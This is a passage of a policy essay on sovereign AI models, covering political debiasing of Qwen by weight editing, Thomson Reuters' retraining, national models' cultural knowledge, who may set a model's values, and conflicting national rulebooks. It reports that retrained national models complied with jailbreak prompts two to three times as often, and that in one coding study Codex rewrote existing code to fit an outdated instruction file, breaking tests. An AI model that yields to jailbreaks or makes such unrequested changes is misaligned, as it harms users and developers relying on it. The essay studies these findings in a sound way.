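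Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature, and the index treats the Taiwanese side as the positive end, so a reader in Beijing would object to the scale. The experiment also used heavily compressed versions that fit on a home computer. Neither point affects the main finding that the refusals disappeared while much of the political position remained. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that newer Qwen models refuse less but steer their answers more. A government that counts refusals could therefore conclude that a model has improved when its avoidance has only become less visible. The paper also found that political sensitivity was entangled with factual knowledge in one Qwen model, which makes it difficult to remove the first without damaging the second.

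The last row of the table is more encouraging. Ko nearly eliminated the problem by telling the model that it was helping a user in Taiwan and that Beijing's claims should not appear as fact. But the instruction more or less contained the answers to the test, and Ko expects that an opposite one would work as well. A ministry can correct a foreign model's framing this way on every subject it thinks of, but it will have more trouble with subjects it overlooks.

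Training from scratch in a friendly country doesn't solve this. Ko also tested Bolt, a model from the American company Nvidia. Bolt's probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic was 0.91 when the question was in simplified characters and 0.06 when it was in traditional ones. The script made almost no difference for similar statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea. Nvidia lists text from Chinese developers' models among Bolt's post-training data, which may be the cause. Ko also found that web pages about Taiwan used Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often in simplified characters as in traditional ones. A model could be trained on either kind of text and still meet South Korea's rule about fresh weights.

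### Thomson, a Chinese model with new values

The most thorough public attempt to replace a model's values comes from the information company Thomson Reuters, which owns the Reuters news agency. In August 2026 it described a model for legal, tax and news work that it had built on Qwen. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a recipe for any institution that wants "SovereignAI", meaning an organization's ability to build, deploy and govern its own AI. The larger version starts from Qwen3.5-397B and the smaller from Qwen3.6-35B.

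The values came first, and the first step was an edit like the one Ko tested. The team recorded the model's internal state just before it answered, once for a set of sensitive prompts and once for neutral ones. With μS and μN as the two averages, the direction to remove is

v = (μS − μN) / ‖μS − μN‖

They then changed selected weight matrices W to W + b(vᵀW), choosing b so that vᵀb = −λ. Then vᵀ(W + b(vᵀW)) = (1 − λ)vᵀW, so the part of the output along v shrinks by the fraction λ and disappears when λ is 1. The ordinary edit sets b = −λv. The Thomson team instead spread the correction over the places where it would least disturb the model's other behavior. For the same reduction in unwanted answers, this caused 51% to 80% less drift on a broad set of other prompts.

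Next the team trained the edited model on pairs of answers, one to prefer and one to avoid. Experts corrected some of the model's own answers to fit a publicly drafted constitution. Three open-source models rewrote others, and an AI judge threw out rewrites that refused or dodged the question. This produced a model called Snowdon. To turn Snowdon into Thomson, the team trained it on 200 billion tokens (pieces of words) of selected text, including proprietary professional material. They finished with more preference training and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, on tasks such as long research reports.

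| Test (score out of 100) | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nearly all tests | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 82.8 |
| Legal work | 73.3 | 72.7 | 78.4 | 78.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |
| Resistance to adversarial prompts | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 | Not tested |

The neutrality result is impressive. It is also consistent with Ko's result on the limits of editing, because the ordinary edit alone achieved only part of the improvement in the team's comparison. Apparently, the model needs examples of what to say in addition to having its old answers removed.

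The row on adversarial prompts shows that Snowdon lost much of Qwen's resistance to manipulation, and that Thomson recovered most of it only through the later, longer stages. On a separate measure of unsafe requests, the team found a drop of less than one point, so the size of the loss depends on the test. A ministry with a small budget might stop after the first step, see a politically neutral model, and release it without realizing it is easier to manipulate.

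Base models from the same country can also differ widely. On the same neutrality test, China's GLM-5.2 scored 91.0 before any retraining, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, also Chinese, scored 31.3. A country that started with GLM would have far less to correct.

Thomson Reuters ran these tests on its own product. A high average can also hide a failure in one language, as Bolt's answers about Taiwan illustrate. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't control Qwen's training data, but argue that this will matter less after a few generations, once each new Thomson is built from the last. That seems right for capabilities, which the team measures constantly, but it's less convincing for framing, since an untested account of a border dispute could pass from one generation to the next indefinitely.

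### Do national models know their countries better?

Sponsors usually promise cultural knowledge as well as independence. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, told governments that sovereign AI "codifies your culture". Chae and colleagues tested this promise in October 2025 on ten models and six languages. They used 100 to 227 multiple-choice questions per language, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams, and ran each model five times. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the languages.

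| Language | National or regional model | Its score | GPT-4o | The foreign model it was built on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | 81.7 | None |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | 98.1 | None |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | 87.6 | None |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 95.1 | Llama 3 8B: 62.4 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 72.7 | Llama 3 8B: 47.1 |

Only the Chinese model beat GPT-4o on questions about its own country. That comparison is unfair to the two small models, which have 8 billion parameters and could not be expected to match one of the largest models in the world. The last column has a fairer comparison, with the Llama model they were adapted from, and they still did slightly worse on questions about Thailand and Norway.

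Fifteen native speakers also rated longer answers from 1 to 5. Typhoon's Thai scored 3.0 for fluency, against 1.0 for Llama's, so the Thai developers had improved the model's Thai but not its knowledge of Thailand. The Nordic model scored poorly on everything. Korea's HyperClovaX did better. When the models continued a passage from a Korean novel, it scored 4.7 for fit with Korean culture, against 4.3 for GPT-4o. These scores are rough because each country had so few raters.

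The safety results were worse. Chae and colleagues combined each of ten harmful requests with 75 known jailbreak prompts, making 750 attempts per model. Llama 3 8B complied 15.6% of the time, and the Thai and Nordic models built on it complied roughly two to three times as often. Retraining for a new language had weakened refusals that everyone wanted to keep. Together with the experiments on DeepSeek and Qwen, these results mean a national team can lose the base model's safety refusals by accident and may have to work deliberately to remove its political ones.

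The models are old now, and the team used only one method of attack. Sponsors can point to better results since then, such as Lu and colleagues' report that Malaysia's homegrown ILMU outperforms global models on Malay benchmarks. But most of what the makers of these early models promised was untrue at the time, although the models did sometimes serve languages that larger models had neglected.

### Buying, adapting or building

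Lu and colleagues order a government's options from buying to building, with control and cost both increasing toward building. Some of these researchers worked on Singapore's SEA-LION models and on Apertus, so they know firsthand what building costs and may be inclined to think it worthwhile. The table follows their scheme, with cost figures from Thomson and South Korea.

| Option | Capability | Cost | Control over behavior |
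|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a foreign developer per request | The best on sale | Little at first; rises with use | Instructions and filters; the developer can change the model |
| Rent a private copy | Close to the best | Cheaper than paying per request if use is heavy | The same, but the version stays fixed for longer |
| Retrain an open-weight model | Close to the best on chosen tasks | About $40 million in all for Thomson | The weights and the specification, though not the original data |
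| Train from scratch | Usually well behind, unless the budget is enormous | $3.5 billion in public money for South Korea's next attempt | Everything, including the choice of data |

Thomson's final training run cost less than $450,000. The $40 million includes staff, experts and a longer period of research, much of which the company can reuse. No more than three dozen engineers and scientists worked on the model. South Korea's new program, which begins in March 2027, will cost nearly ninety times that $40 million before private companies add their share. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion won will buy 10,000 Nvidia processors. The most independent option on the list therefore begins with a very large purchase from an American company that needs U.S. government permission to export the processors. SemiAnalysis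 thinks the first Korean contest showed that training a decent model from scratch may be cheaper than most people assume, but South Korea is now aiming for a frontier model.

A government can also keep its own documents in a database and have a purchased model answer from them. SkillsFuture Singapore, the state's adult training agency, analyzes 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way. The agency gets some control over the facts in the model's answers without having to train the model, but the developer still determines what the model refuses to do.

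For most countries that want control over a model's behavior, retraining a foreign one looks like the best value. It costs a small fraction of what building a model does, and the experiments suggest that well-funded, careful retraining can remove most of what a government would object to in a foreign base model. Lu and colleagues expect governments to mix the options, using bought models for routine work and their own where an error or a loss of access would do real damage. That is sensible, but it means a country will have several specifications in force at once.

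### What if people use the foreign model anyway?

A national specification has no effect on people who never use the national model. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Korea University professor Lee Seong-yeob says that once a frontier-level Korean model exists, companies and public bodies will probably choose it over the winners of the original contest. If Koreans would abandon a weaker national model for a stronger Korean one, they would presumably abandon it for ChatGPT too. Estonia's students preferred ordinary ChatGPT to a version their government had commissioned, even though that version was built on the same technology.

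The usual reply is that many people who rely on a model don't choose it. A citizen who applies for a permit gets whatever model the office uses. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* explains that Japan's government has begun trials of Japanese models on its internal AI platform because it wants models that fit the country's vocabulary and values. Upstage plans to put its model into Daum, a web portal that Koreans already visit. Such a model has to be good enough for the task, which is much easier than being the best. The science ministry seems to have moved in this direction. It now talks of getting close to the world's open-weight models, after conceding that Claude Mythos and other advances had changed the competition.

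This reply works for public services and for emergencies such as the June cutoff, when a mediocre model would have been much better than none. It works less well for the conversations in which framing matters most. Someone who wants to know who started a war, or whether the president is corrupt, asks at home on a phone and can pick any app. A government can win those users only with a model nearly as good as the foreign ones, and on present evidence the affordable way to get such a model is to retrain a foreign one. The argument about weak models is therefore strongest against countries that insist on training from scratch.

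According to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026), the first services built on the contest's models open to the public this month. Koreans can choose whether to use them, so South Korea will soon have some evidence of its own.

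## Who may speak for a country's values

A government that builds its own model can write whatever specification it likes, and one that licenses a foreign model can bargain or legislate for some of the same control. Neither power gives it a right to decide what the model tells people. The usual case for such a right is an argument from self-determination:

1. A people may govern the systems that shape its public life.
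2. A widely used AI model is such a system.
3. The government acts for the people.
4. So the government may set the model's rules.

### Does the argument work?

Both main UN human rights covenants begin with the right of all peoples to self-determination, including in their cultural development. Few would deny that Estonia may decide what its schools teach. But governing a system doesn't always include deciding its content. Most democracies apply libel and competition law to newspapers without telling editors what to print. Self-determination therefore supports rules on a chatbot's data, liability and disclosures better than it supports a rule on how the chatbot describes the country's last war.

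The argument from self-determination also assumes that everyone agrees on who the people are. In Kashmir, that is what the dispute is about, and some Kashmiris want independence from both India and Pakistan. Self-determination can't determine who may tell a model how to answer questions about Kashmir's status, because one would first have to settle which people the Kashmiris belong to.

The political theorist Landemore notes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Whether a model shapes public life also depends on what people use it for. ChatGPT surely affects public life when it teaches history or summarizes an election, but not when it repairs a spreadsheet.

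The weakest premise is that the government acts for the people. Suppose a monarch whose subjects can't vote him out wants a chatbot that presents the monarchy's political line, as the UAE reportedly hoped to get from OpenAI. Other states will accept his signature on a treaty because he controls the country, but that control isn't evidence of what his subjects value. Defending him by pointing to his subjects' apparent contentment is circular if he also controls the information they would need to judge him, since a chatbot that omits his failures helps produce that contentment. A better defense is that a foreign company has no mandate from these people either.

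An elected government has a much better claim, but it can still fail to represent some of its people. For example, it might ban the promotion of LGBTQ content and expect ChatGPT to comply, yet a gay teenager who asks the chatbot a question belongs to the people as much as anyone who voted for the ban. Majorities often make rules for minorities, but there is less need for a common rule here than for speed limits, which have to apply to every driver, because the answer one user gets about gay rights doesn't change the answers others get. The government's claim is stronger if an independent court has reviewed the law and the minority can campaign against it, though campaigning gets harder when the country's most popular chatbot won't discuss the subject.

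A Turkish citizen in Berlin can vote in Turkish elections but uses ChatGPT under whatever rules OpenAI applies in Germany. A German who has lived in Istanbul for twenty years can't vote in those elections but would get the Turkish rules. If the Turkish government's authority over the model came from acting for the Turkish people, its rules should apply to the citizen in Berlin and not to the German in Istanbul. Companies would then have to check passports, and dissidents in exile would still be under their government's restrictions. In practice, governments make rules for a territory, which is a sensible way to run a legal system, but the territory a rule covers is a poor guide to whose values it expresses.

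The argument gives a government a good claim over the models its own offices use, and a reasonable one over services on its territory if it acts through published laws that courts can review. It gives very little support for telling a model what to assert as fact, because a vote cannot change what happened in Beijing in 1989.

### Human rights, the developer or the user

Universal human rights would protect people whom their government may fail to represent. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to receive information "regardless of frontiers", which fits a foreign chatbot well. Most states have since accepted a similar right by treaty, so a developer that respects it isn't simply exporting its own country's values. Anthropic tried something like this in its 2023 constitution for Claude. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) traces that document's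 sources, which included most of the Declaration's first 27 articles, along with Apple's terms of service and a set of rules from DeepMind.

Human rights are too general to settle most disputes about a model's behavior. No article covers how to describe Kashmir, and a request for an argument denying the Holocaust brings free expression into conflict with protection from hatred. In practice, the developer will have to interpret the rights. One can reply that a standard doesn't have to decide everything to be useful. Human rights rule out a model that helps to persecute people or hides health information from them, even if a majority wants it, and they leave other questions to some other procedure.

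That procedure could be the developer's own judgment. The developer knows the model best, can refuse a government whose own citizens can't, and can put its principles in writing. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a written constitution much more easily than the opaque choices of crowdworkers who rate a model's answers.

But the people who write these principles are few, and nobody elected them. A commentary on Lawfare, an American site about law and security, describes frontier models as the product of a handful of employees' views and of "internal, opaque, and unsettled processes". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, credits Anthropic with resisting the Pentagon more forcefully than any other major AI company has resisted any government, but argues that the use of AI to pick bombing targets shouldn't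 depend on one chief executive's moral fortitude. It also argues that a very thorough company constitution can make questions look settled when the public should still be debating them.

The best reply is that companies will make these choices whether or not they publish them, and people can contest only what they can read. Lawfare's commentary accepts that such documents could give the public something to contest. But publishing them helps only if objections can change the text, and so far the public has had little part in writing it. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote Claude's January 2026 constitution with help from a few outside experts and the model itself.

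If each user could choose the model's values, nobody would have to speak for the country. A devout user, a secular one and an exile in Berlin could each get the answers they want. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) argues that people inside today's AI systems have "no exit and no voice". It proposes letting them leave with their data and having local stewards, rather than a few firms, run the systems.

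Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, objects that people can choose freely among the options on a screen without having any influence over what those options are. Private choice may also damage public life. If every voter has a chatbot that agrees with them, as GPT did with its users on abortion in Timoneda's tests, voters may have trouble arguing from the same facts. Letting users choose a perspective but not the facts can address this second worry, and OpenAI's objectivity default does roughly that. Daly's objection is harder to answer, because the threat of leaving gives users some influence only if another model is nearly as good.

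User choice also requires someone to set a default, because most people never change one. If neither the government nor the company can be relied on to know what the public wants, the obvious alternative is to ask the public.

### Asking the public directly

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, polled a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, Axios reported in *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). They asked each person to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 40 rules for a chatbot and let them add rules for others to vote on, according to the instructions reproduced in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The organizers turned the results into 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution, and trained a model on them. Landemore reports that in some areas this model was less biased than the one trained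 on Anthropic's constitution.

A vote of this kind can amount to majority rule, as *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns, and then the gay teenager is no better off than under an elected government. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models*, a later framework that lets any group write a constitution for an open-weight model, a principle survives only if every opinion group supports it. Suppose one group makes up 80% of a country and another makes up 20%. Rule A has the support of 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one, while rule B has 60% in both. A simple count favors rule A, by 74% to 60%. Multiplying the groups' support instead favors rule B, by 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6) to 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1). But requiring every group's support lets any sizable group block a principle, so the constitution may leave out the subjects people fight over.

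In 2025, OpenAI had more than 1,000 people around the world rank possible answers to contested prompts, and compared their rankings with the Model Spec. They mostly agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI revised some of it where they didn't. Unlike most such exercises, this one changed a document that a deployed model follows. But OpenAI decided which disagreements to act on, and the sample included too few people from any one country to establish what that country wants. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to prototype ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised that program, says it never came close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

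The Swiss researchers behind the national model Apertus wrote their Swiss AI Charter before consulting the public. The charter has 11 articles and draws on Swiss and global constitutional norms for controversial topics. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the researchers then asked 163 Swiss residents, recruited through an online panel and a university laboratory, whether they agreed with the articles. The team concluded that the charter captures shared Swiss values and used it in training, where another language model judged Apertus's answers against it.

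That conclusion is too strong. A sample of 163 can show that the charter isn't wildly unpopular, but not whether French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss, or natives and immigrants, read it the same way. People also tend to agree with general principles and then disagree about cases. And the residents were assessing a text somebody else had written, so they couldn't easily say what it lacked. The team plans to open the charter to revision by other institutions and communities. Some objections could come from people who already use the model through Public AI, a nonprofit that gives the public access to Apertus and other national models.

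All these exercises leave the organizer free to ignore the result. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes giving the public actual power by having a randomly selected citizens' council choose the constitutions for models the US government buys. Landemore proposes a global process in three stages, so that there is at least a rough text if time runs short. AI companies would first consult their users through their chatbots and report the results by region. People would then deliberate with one another online, and finally national citizens' assemblies, referendums and a global assembly could amend or replace the earlier drafts. Landemore admits that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that most early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them.

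### A living constitution for Denmark

Beltoft and colleagues, who work at the University of Southern Denmark, published the most detailed national procedure in November 2026. They want a constitution for a Danish sovereign model that citizens can keep revising, because both values and the ways people use the model will change. They ask that each section be separately replaceable, that each statement have a source, and that the text disclose who wrote it and for whom. The process would go roughly like this:

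1. The drafters start from existing material. For values, they could use a 2016 survey in which 300,000 Danes ranked the welfare society, freedom and trust highest. For norms, they could use professional ethics in fields such as medicine and journalism. Danish and EU law set the minimum.
2. Any citizen can propose a provision or dispute an existing one.
3. A joint committee of model developers and citizens debates the proposals and decides. It also labels each provision it accepts as settled, contested or underdetermined.
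4. The committee reviews the contested provisions at regular intervals, and can promote a minority's wording or mark the matter as settled.
5. The developers train the model on the text, and the cycle starts again.

The most original part is the labeling of provisions as settled or contested. A provision is settled if nobody seriously objects to it or if it rests on human rights. It is contested only if the disagreement is about values, not facts, survives informed debate, and divides social groups rather than a few individuals. For contested provisions, the constitution includes the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with equal standing. The same committee has to draft both, because a separate body might write the minority's version badly.

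Suppose Danes disagree about what the model should say on the circumcision of boys. The main wording might stress the child's right to decide later, while Jewish and Muslim families might want the model to treat circumcision as a normal religious practice. Both texts would go into the constitution. The developers could then have the model explain both positions, use the main one by default and let some services switch to the other, or refer the matter to a person. Recording both texts is much better than holding a vote that leaves no record of the losing side's position, and it lets outsiders notice if the same group loses every time.

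The committee deliberately leaves underdetermined provisions open. The main example is a conflict between legal systems, such as when somebody uses the Danish model abroad. The text would say only that the model should act lawfully wherever it operates. This modest rule is close to OpenAI's legal-compliance exception and has the same weakness when the foreign law is bad.

No citizens have yet taken part, and nobody has trained a model this way. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers, to find out whether saboteurs could take over. Each proposal was secretly either harmful or harmless. Honest committee members judged proposals correctly 85% of the time, while dishonest ones voted for harmful proposals 95% of the time. When saboteurs focused on pushing harmful proposals, the process reliably resisted takeover until they made up more than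 55% of citizens. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, it resisted takeover until they made up 80%, but many good proposals got stuck in the queue.

These figures sound reassuring, but they depend on an assumption that no developer is ever a saboteur. If b of the 50 members are bad, a harmful proposal can expect

0.15 × (50 − b) + 0.95 × b = 7.5 + 0.8b votes.

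It needs 25, so it will usually pass once b reaches 22. When developers hold half the seats, saboteurs would need 22 of the 25 citizens' seats. When developers hold three quarters, the committee has fewer than 22 citizens. The simulation results for populations with at least 75% saboteurs follow this arithmetic closely.

| Seats held by developers | Typical share of harmless provisions in the constitution |
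|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 75% | 100% |
| All | 100% |

Taken literally, the table implies that the public should be left out. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that more developer seats mean less power for citizens. In a country where the government appoints the developers, the assumption would protect the government's text from its citizens. In the simulation, harm is also a fact that honest people usually recognize, but in the circumcision case honest people disagree about which wording is harmful. The simulation therefore tests resistance to sabotage and reveals little about ordinary political conflict.

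Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge a harder problem. Somebody has to design the procedure, and decide who counts as the public, before anyone has authorized it. Danish law has recognized the people of Greenland as a separate people with a right to self-determination since 2009, so even in Denmark the drafters would have to decide whether one constitution could cover the whole kingdom. Still, a government that had to publish such choices, along with the minority's objections, would find it much harder to present its own preferences as the nation's.

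### Can anyone measure a nation's values in a model?

A country that has agreed on a constitution for its model will want to know whether the model follows it. Developers can train a model on a custom constitution, as Chen and colleagues did with Thomson, but testing whether it worked requires some idea of what a value is. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 influential papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most never define values. The papers mostly use preferences instead, such as which of two answers a person picks. But someone may pick the politer answer without caring much about politeness, and their choice can't show that they thought both answers were bad.

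Averages can also hide disagreement. If half a country thinks euthanasia is a right and half thinks it's murder, the average position is undecided, even though there may be no undecided citizens. Averages can hide a similar split within a model. In an earlier study by the GYROval team, two Russian models, YandexGPT and GigaChat, chose the individualist option in some situations and the collectivist one in others, so their average scores made them look moderate. A government can't use its official positions as the standard either, because the gap between American models and American votes at the UN may reflect diplomacy as much as values.

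*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) tests how stable such scores are. It uses 224 short scenarios, one for every combination of seven subjects, four roles and eight values. Each offers two reasonable courses of action, with no correct answer. The answers place a model on two scales from research on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One runs from sacred to secular values, and the other from obedience to "emancipative" values such as autonomy and equality. A score of 0.7 means the model chose the secular or emancipative option 70% of the time.

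Scores on the test depended heavily on the model's role. Across the 20 models tested, the average was 0.57 when the model acted on a user's behalf and 0.80 when it judged somebody else's behavior. The subject mattered almost as much, with averages of 0.55 for science and 0.76 for family life. Role affected some models much more than others. On the emancipative scale, DeepSeek's score changed by only 0.07 between roles, while GigaChat 2 Max's changed by 0.46. Translating the scenarios into Russian usually changed scores by only 0.03 or 0.04.

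The order of the models was more stable. Didenko and colleagues measured this with Kendall's W, which, without its correction for ties, is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of roles and n is the number of models. S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank across the roles and the average total. W is 1 if the models rank in the same order in every role, and it would average 0.25 if the orders in the four roles were random. W was 0.74 on the emancipative scale and 0.51 on the sacred–secular scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first or second in every role, while T-Lite, a small Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on the emancipative scale.

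So the test can fairly reliably identify the most and least emancipative models. It can't establish that a model has Danish values, because no people, Danish or otherwise, have answered the scenarios. Didenko and colleagues also refuse to place models on a map of countries, because the countries' positions come from a different kind of score. That is a good reason to be cautious about a comparison by The Economist, cited by Landemore, which found that 25 frontier models often held more extreme values than the average respondent in 88 countries, and were sometimes more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. The models may well lean that way, but how far they lean could depend on the questions.

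GYROval may understate the instability, because it used only one wording for each scenario. It cites an earlier study in which rewording the prompts brought W below 0.55 on 10 of 25 benchmark tasks, though those tasks didn't measure values. In another study it cites, the values that models expressed in a questionnaire barely correlated with those in their free-text answers (the median correlation was 0.04). GYROval also always presented the options in the same order, usually with the secular or emancipative one second, so a model that favors second options would look more liberal than it is.

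Governments that make values a condition of approval, as Russia's new law does for its privileged models, should have to publish the test, because the choice of questions and tasks can change the result. An official could fail a foreign model for being too liberal by asking mostly about family life and having it judge other people's behavior, while a developer could get the same model to pass, without retraining it, by asking about science and having it act for a user.

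## Whether one model can follow many national specifications

Even if every country settled whose values its rules should express, a developer with one model and dozens of national rulebooks would still face two problems. The rules might sometimes leave the model nothing it is allowed to say, and training the model on one country's rules might change its behavior on other subjects or for users in other countries.

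### What coherence means

One can treat a specification as a rule that takes a request and its context and gives the set of responses the model may choose from. The context includes who is asking, from where, and what instructions the model has received. The core contains the rules common to all countries, and a national overlay contains the rules added for one of them. Let K(x, c) be the responses that the core permits to request x in context c, and let Oᵢ(x, c) be the responses that country i's overlay permits. The national version for country i then permits

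Pᵢ(x, c) = K(x, c) ∩ Oᵢ(x, c)

which means only the responses in both sets. If several countries' overlays apply to one request, a response has to be in all of their sets as well as in K. The arrangement is coherent if at least one response remains for every request and context that can arise.

A national overlay can leave the model with no permitted response by contradicting itself, for example by requiring a full answer to every question about the nation's history while banning any mention of its civil war. An overlay can also be consistent but permit only responses that break a core rule. The developer must then either leave the model with no permitted response or let the overlay override the rule, in which case the rule was never really part of the core. Two overlays that each work in their own country can also conflict, leaving no permitted response to a request that falls under both.

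By this definition, a model can give different answers in different countries and still be coherent, because the country is part of the context. But a core rule against lying limits how much the answers can differ. If one version states in its own voice that a region belongs wholly to India, and another states that it belongs wholly to Pakistan, at least one of them is saying something false and breaking that rule, even though the two claims never appear in the same conversation. Each version can avoid this by attributing its claim to the country's law.

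Because refusing also counts as a response, bans are much easier to combine than duties. A model can obey any number of bans at once by declining everything that any country bans. France's law against Holocaust denial can't conflict with another country's law unless that country requires denial. So overlays can conflict only if at least one of them requires the model to say something or limits refusals, as China's national standard does. But coherence of this kind isn't worth much by itself, because a model that observed every country's bans everywhere could hardly discuss twentieth-century history.

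### One document for two countries

Suppose countries A and B both claim an island. Each requires by law that any document about the island that an AI system drafts for its officials say the island belongs to that country and not suggest otherwise. Each also requires licensed systems to carry out officials' lawful requests. (The American purchasing agency's proposed clause against vendors' refusals would partly do this.) The two countries' fisheries ministries agree on catch limits around the island and ask an AI agent to draft one text for both.

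| What the agent does | A's law | B's law | OpenAI's defaults on honesty and objectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes that the island belongs to A | Satisfied | Broken | Broken |
| Writes that the island belongs to B | Broken | Satisfied | Broken |
| Writes both sentences | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Writes that both countries claim it | Broken | Broken | Satisfied |
| Leaves out ownership | Broken | Broken | Probably satisfied |
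| Declines and explains why | Broken | Broken | Satisfied |

No response satisfies both laws, so none is permitted, whatever the core contains. If the laws didn't require the agent to do the work, declining would be the only permitted response, and the ministries would have to write the text themselves.

Under the Model Spec, the model defaults to inaction when root rules conflict. This rule dates back at least to the version that OpenAI (2025) published in February. It probably survived the October 2026 revision, since Mowshowitz found no fundamental change to the hierarchy, although Newsroom America reports that OpenAI updated the chain of command's rules for resolving conflicts.

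However, the rule doesn't clearly cover this case, because OpenAI puts compliance with law at the system level, not the root level. When instructions at the same level conflict, OpenAI has the model follow the later message. If OpenAI sent A's overlay in one system message and B's in the next, the model would treat the island as B's. If both overlays were in the same message, the model would have only general advice to look for conflicts, resolve them by the overall purpose of the task, and avoid irreversible harm in agentic work. A sensible agent would probably stop and tell both ministries that no single text can meet both laws.

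Stopping can favor one side, though. If A would rather have no agreement on fishing, it gets what it wants when the agent stops, and any country could block joint documents on a subject by legislating about it. Diplomats get around such deadlocks with wording that both sides can tolerate. Since 2012, for example, Kosovo has appeared at regional meetings with an asterisk after its name and a footnote stating that the designation is without prejudice to positions on its status. That worked because officials on both sides had the discretion to accept it. An agent that must follow two overlays to the letter has no such discretion, and a developer would be unwise to let the agent give itself any.

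A model may also detect a conflict and still handle it badly. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Wu (2026) built 40 small software projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Two coding agents added a feature to each project, in 320 runs total. Without further guidance, 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. OpenAI's Codex went further in a quarter of its 80 runs and changed the old code to fit the file, which made tests fail in 17 of those 20 cases.

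Adding one sentence that gave the code precedence raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. Wu attributes the original behavior to rank, because the file reaches the model as an instruction and the code only as tool output. Similarly, an agent that receives A's law in a system message and finds B's law through a web search may well mention the conflict to everyone and still treat the island as A's. A sentence about precedence would fix the agent's behavior, but no developer will want to write one, because it would require deciding which country's law comes first.

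### How the possible conflicts multiply

If n countries have mutually incompatible rules on one topic, n(n − 1)/2 pairs of overlays could conflict. Ten overlays make 45 pairs, and fifty make 1,225. Most of these pairs will rarely or never conflict in practice, since a request has to fall under both overlays at once, and few people need a document that satisfies both Danish and Thai rules on the same border. But conflicts should become more common as agents take on more cross-border work, such as contracts, shipping papers and joint research.

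One model may be unable to follow three national specifications even if each pair of them is compatible. Suppose three countries regulate which names documents may use for the same strait. One accepts "North Strait" or "East Strait", another accepts "East Strait" or "West Strait", and a third accepts "North Strait" or "West Strait". Any two countries have an accepted name in common, but no name is acceptable to all three.

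Even a specification with a single author contains conflicting rules. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, define an inconsistency much as above. Two rules of equal authority are inconsistent if some feasible situation triggers both and, given the surrounding text, no behavior satisfies both. They split the Model Spec of August 18, 2026, into 405 rules, which make over 80,000 pairs, and used an AI model to look for conflicts among related rules. For each conflict, the model had to describe a concrete situation, show that both rules applied, and explain why nothing else in the Spec resolved the conflict.

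The search produced 13 candidates for $55.62, and two reviewers confirmed five of them. None of the confirmed conflicts was between root rules. In one, a developer wants only a translation of the sentence "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand", for a program to read. Under one rule, the model should transform text without comment, but under another it should point out false premises. A ministry that uses an automatic translator for a neighbor's press releases would face the same conflict whenever a release mentioned the disputed island.

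The confirmed conflict at the system level is about national law. One rule requires the model to operate within applicable law, including local law for local deployments, and another requires it to tell the user about anything it omits for legal reasons. The model can't follow both if a law requires an omission and forbids mentioning it. OpenAI had evidently added the promise of a notice to the Spec by August 2026, outside the red-line section, so the promise no longer appeared only in the February post. As Xie and colleagues quote it, the rule isn't limited to ChatGPT, and because it is a system-level rule, OpenAI could switch it off but application developers couldn't. A civil servant using a government version may therefore have more protection than the red-line section suggests. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally. It replaced that version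 of the Spec in October, so the wording may have changed since.

The method compares rules only at the same level of authority, mostly two at a time, and nobody knows how many conflicts it missed. When the researchers used the same groups of rules but didn't require the model to justify each report, it reported 221 conflicts, of which only three were real. The Spec resolved most of the others with an exception, an example or a ranking. OpenAI can write such exceptions because it drafts all the rules. Two parliaments legislating separately will not write exceptions for each other, so a larger share of the apparent conflicts between national overlays should be real.

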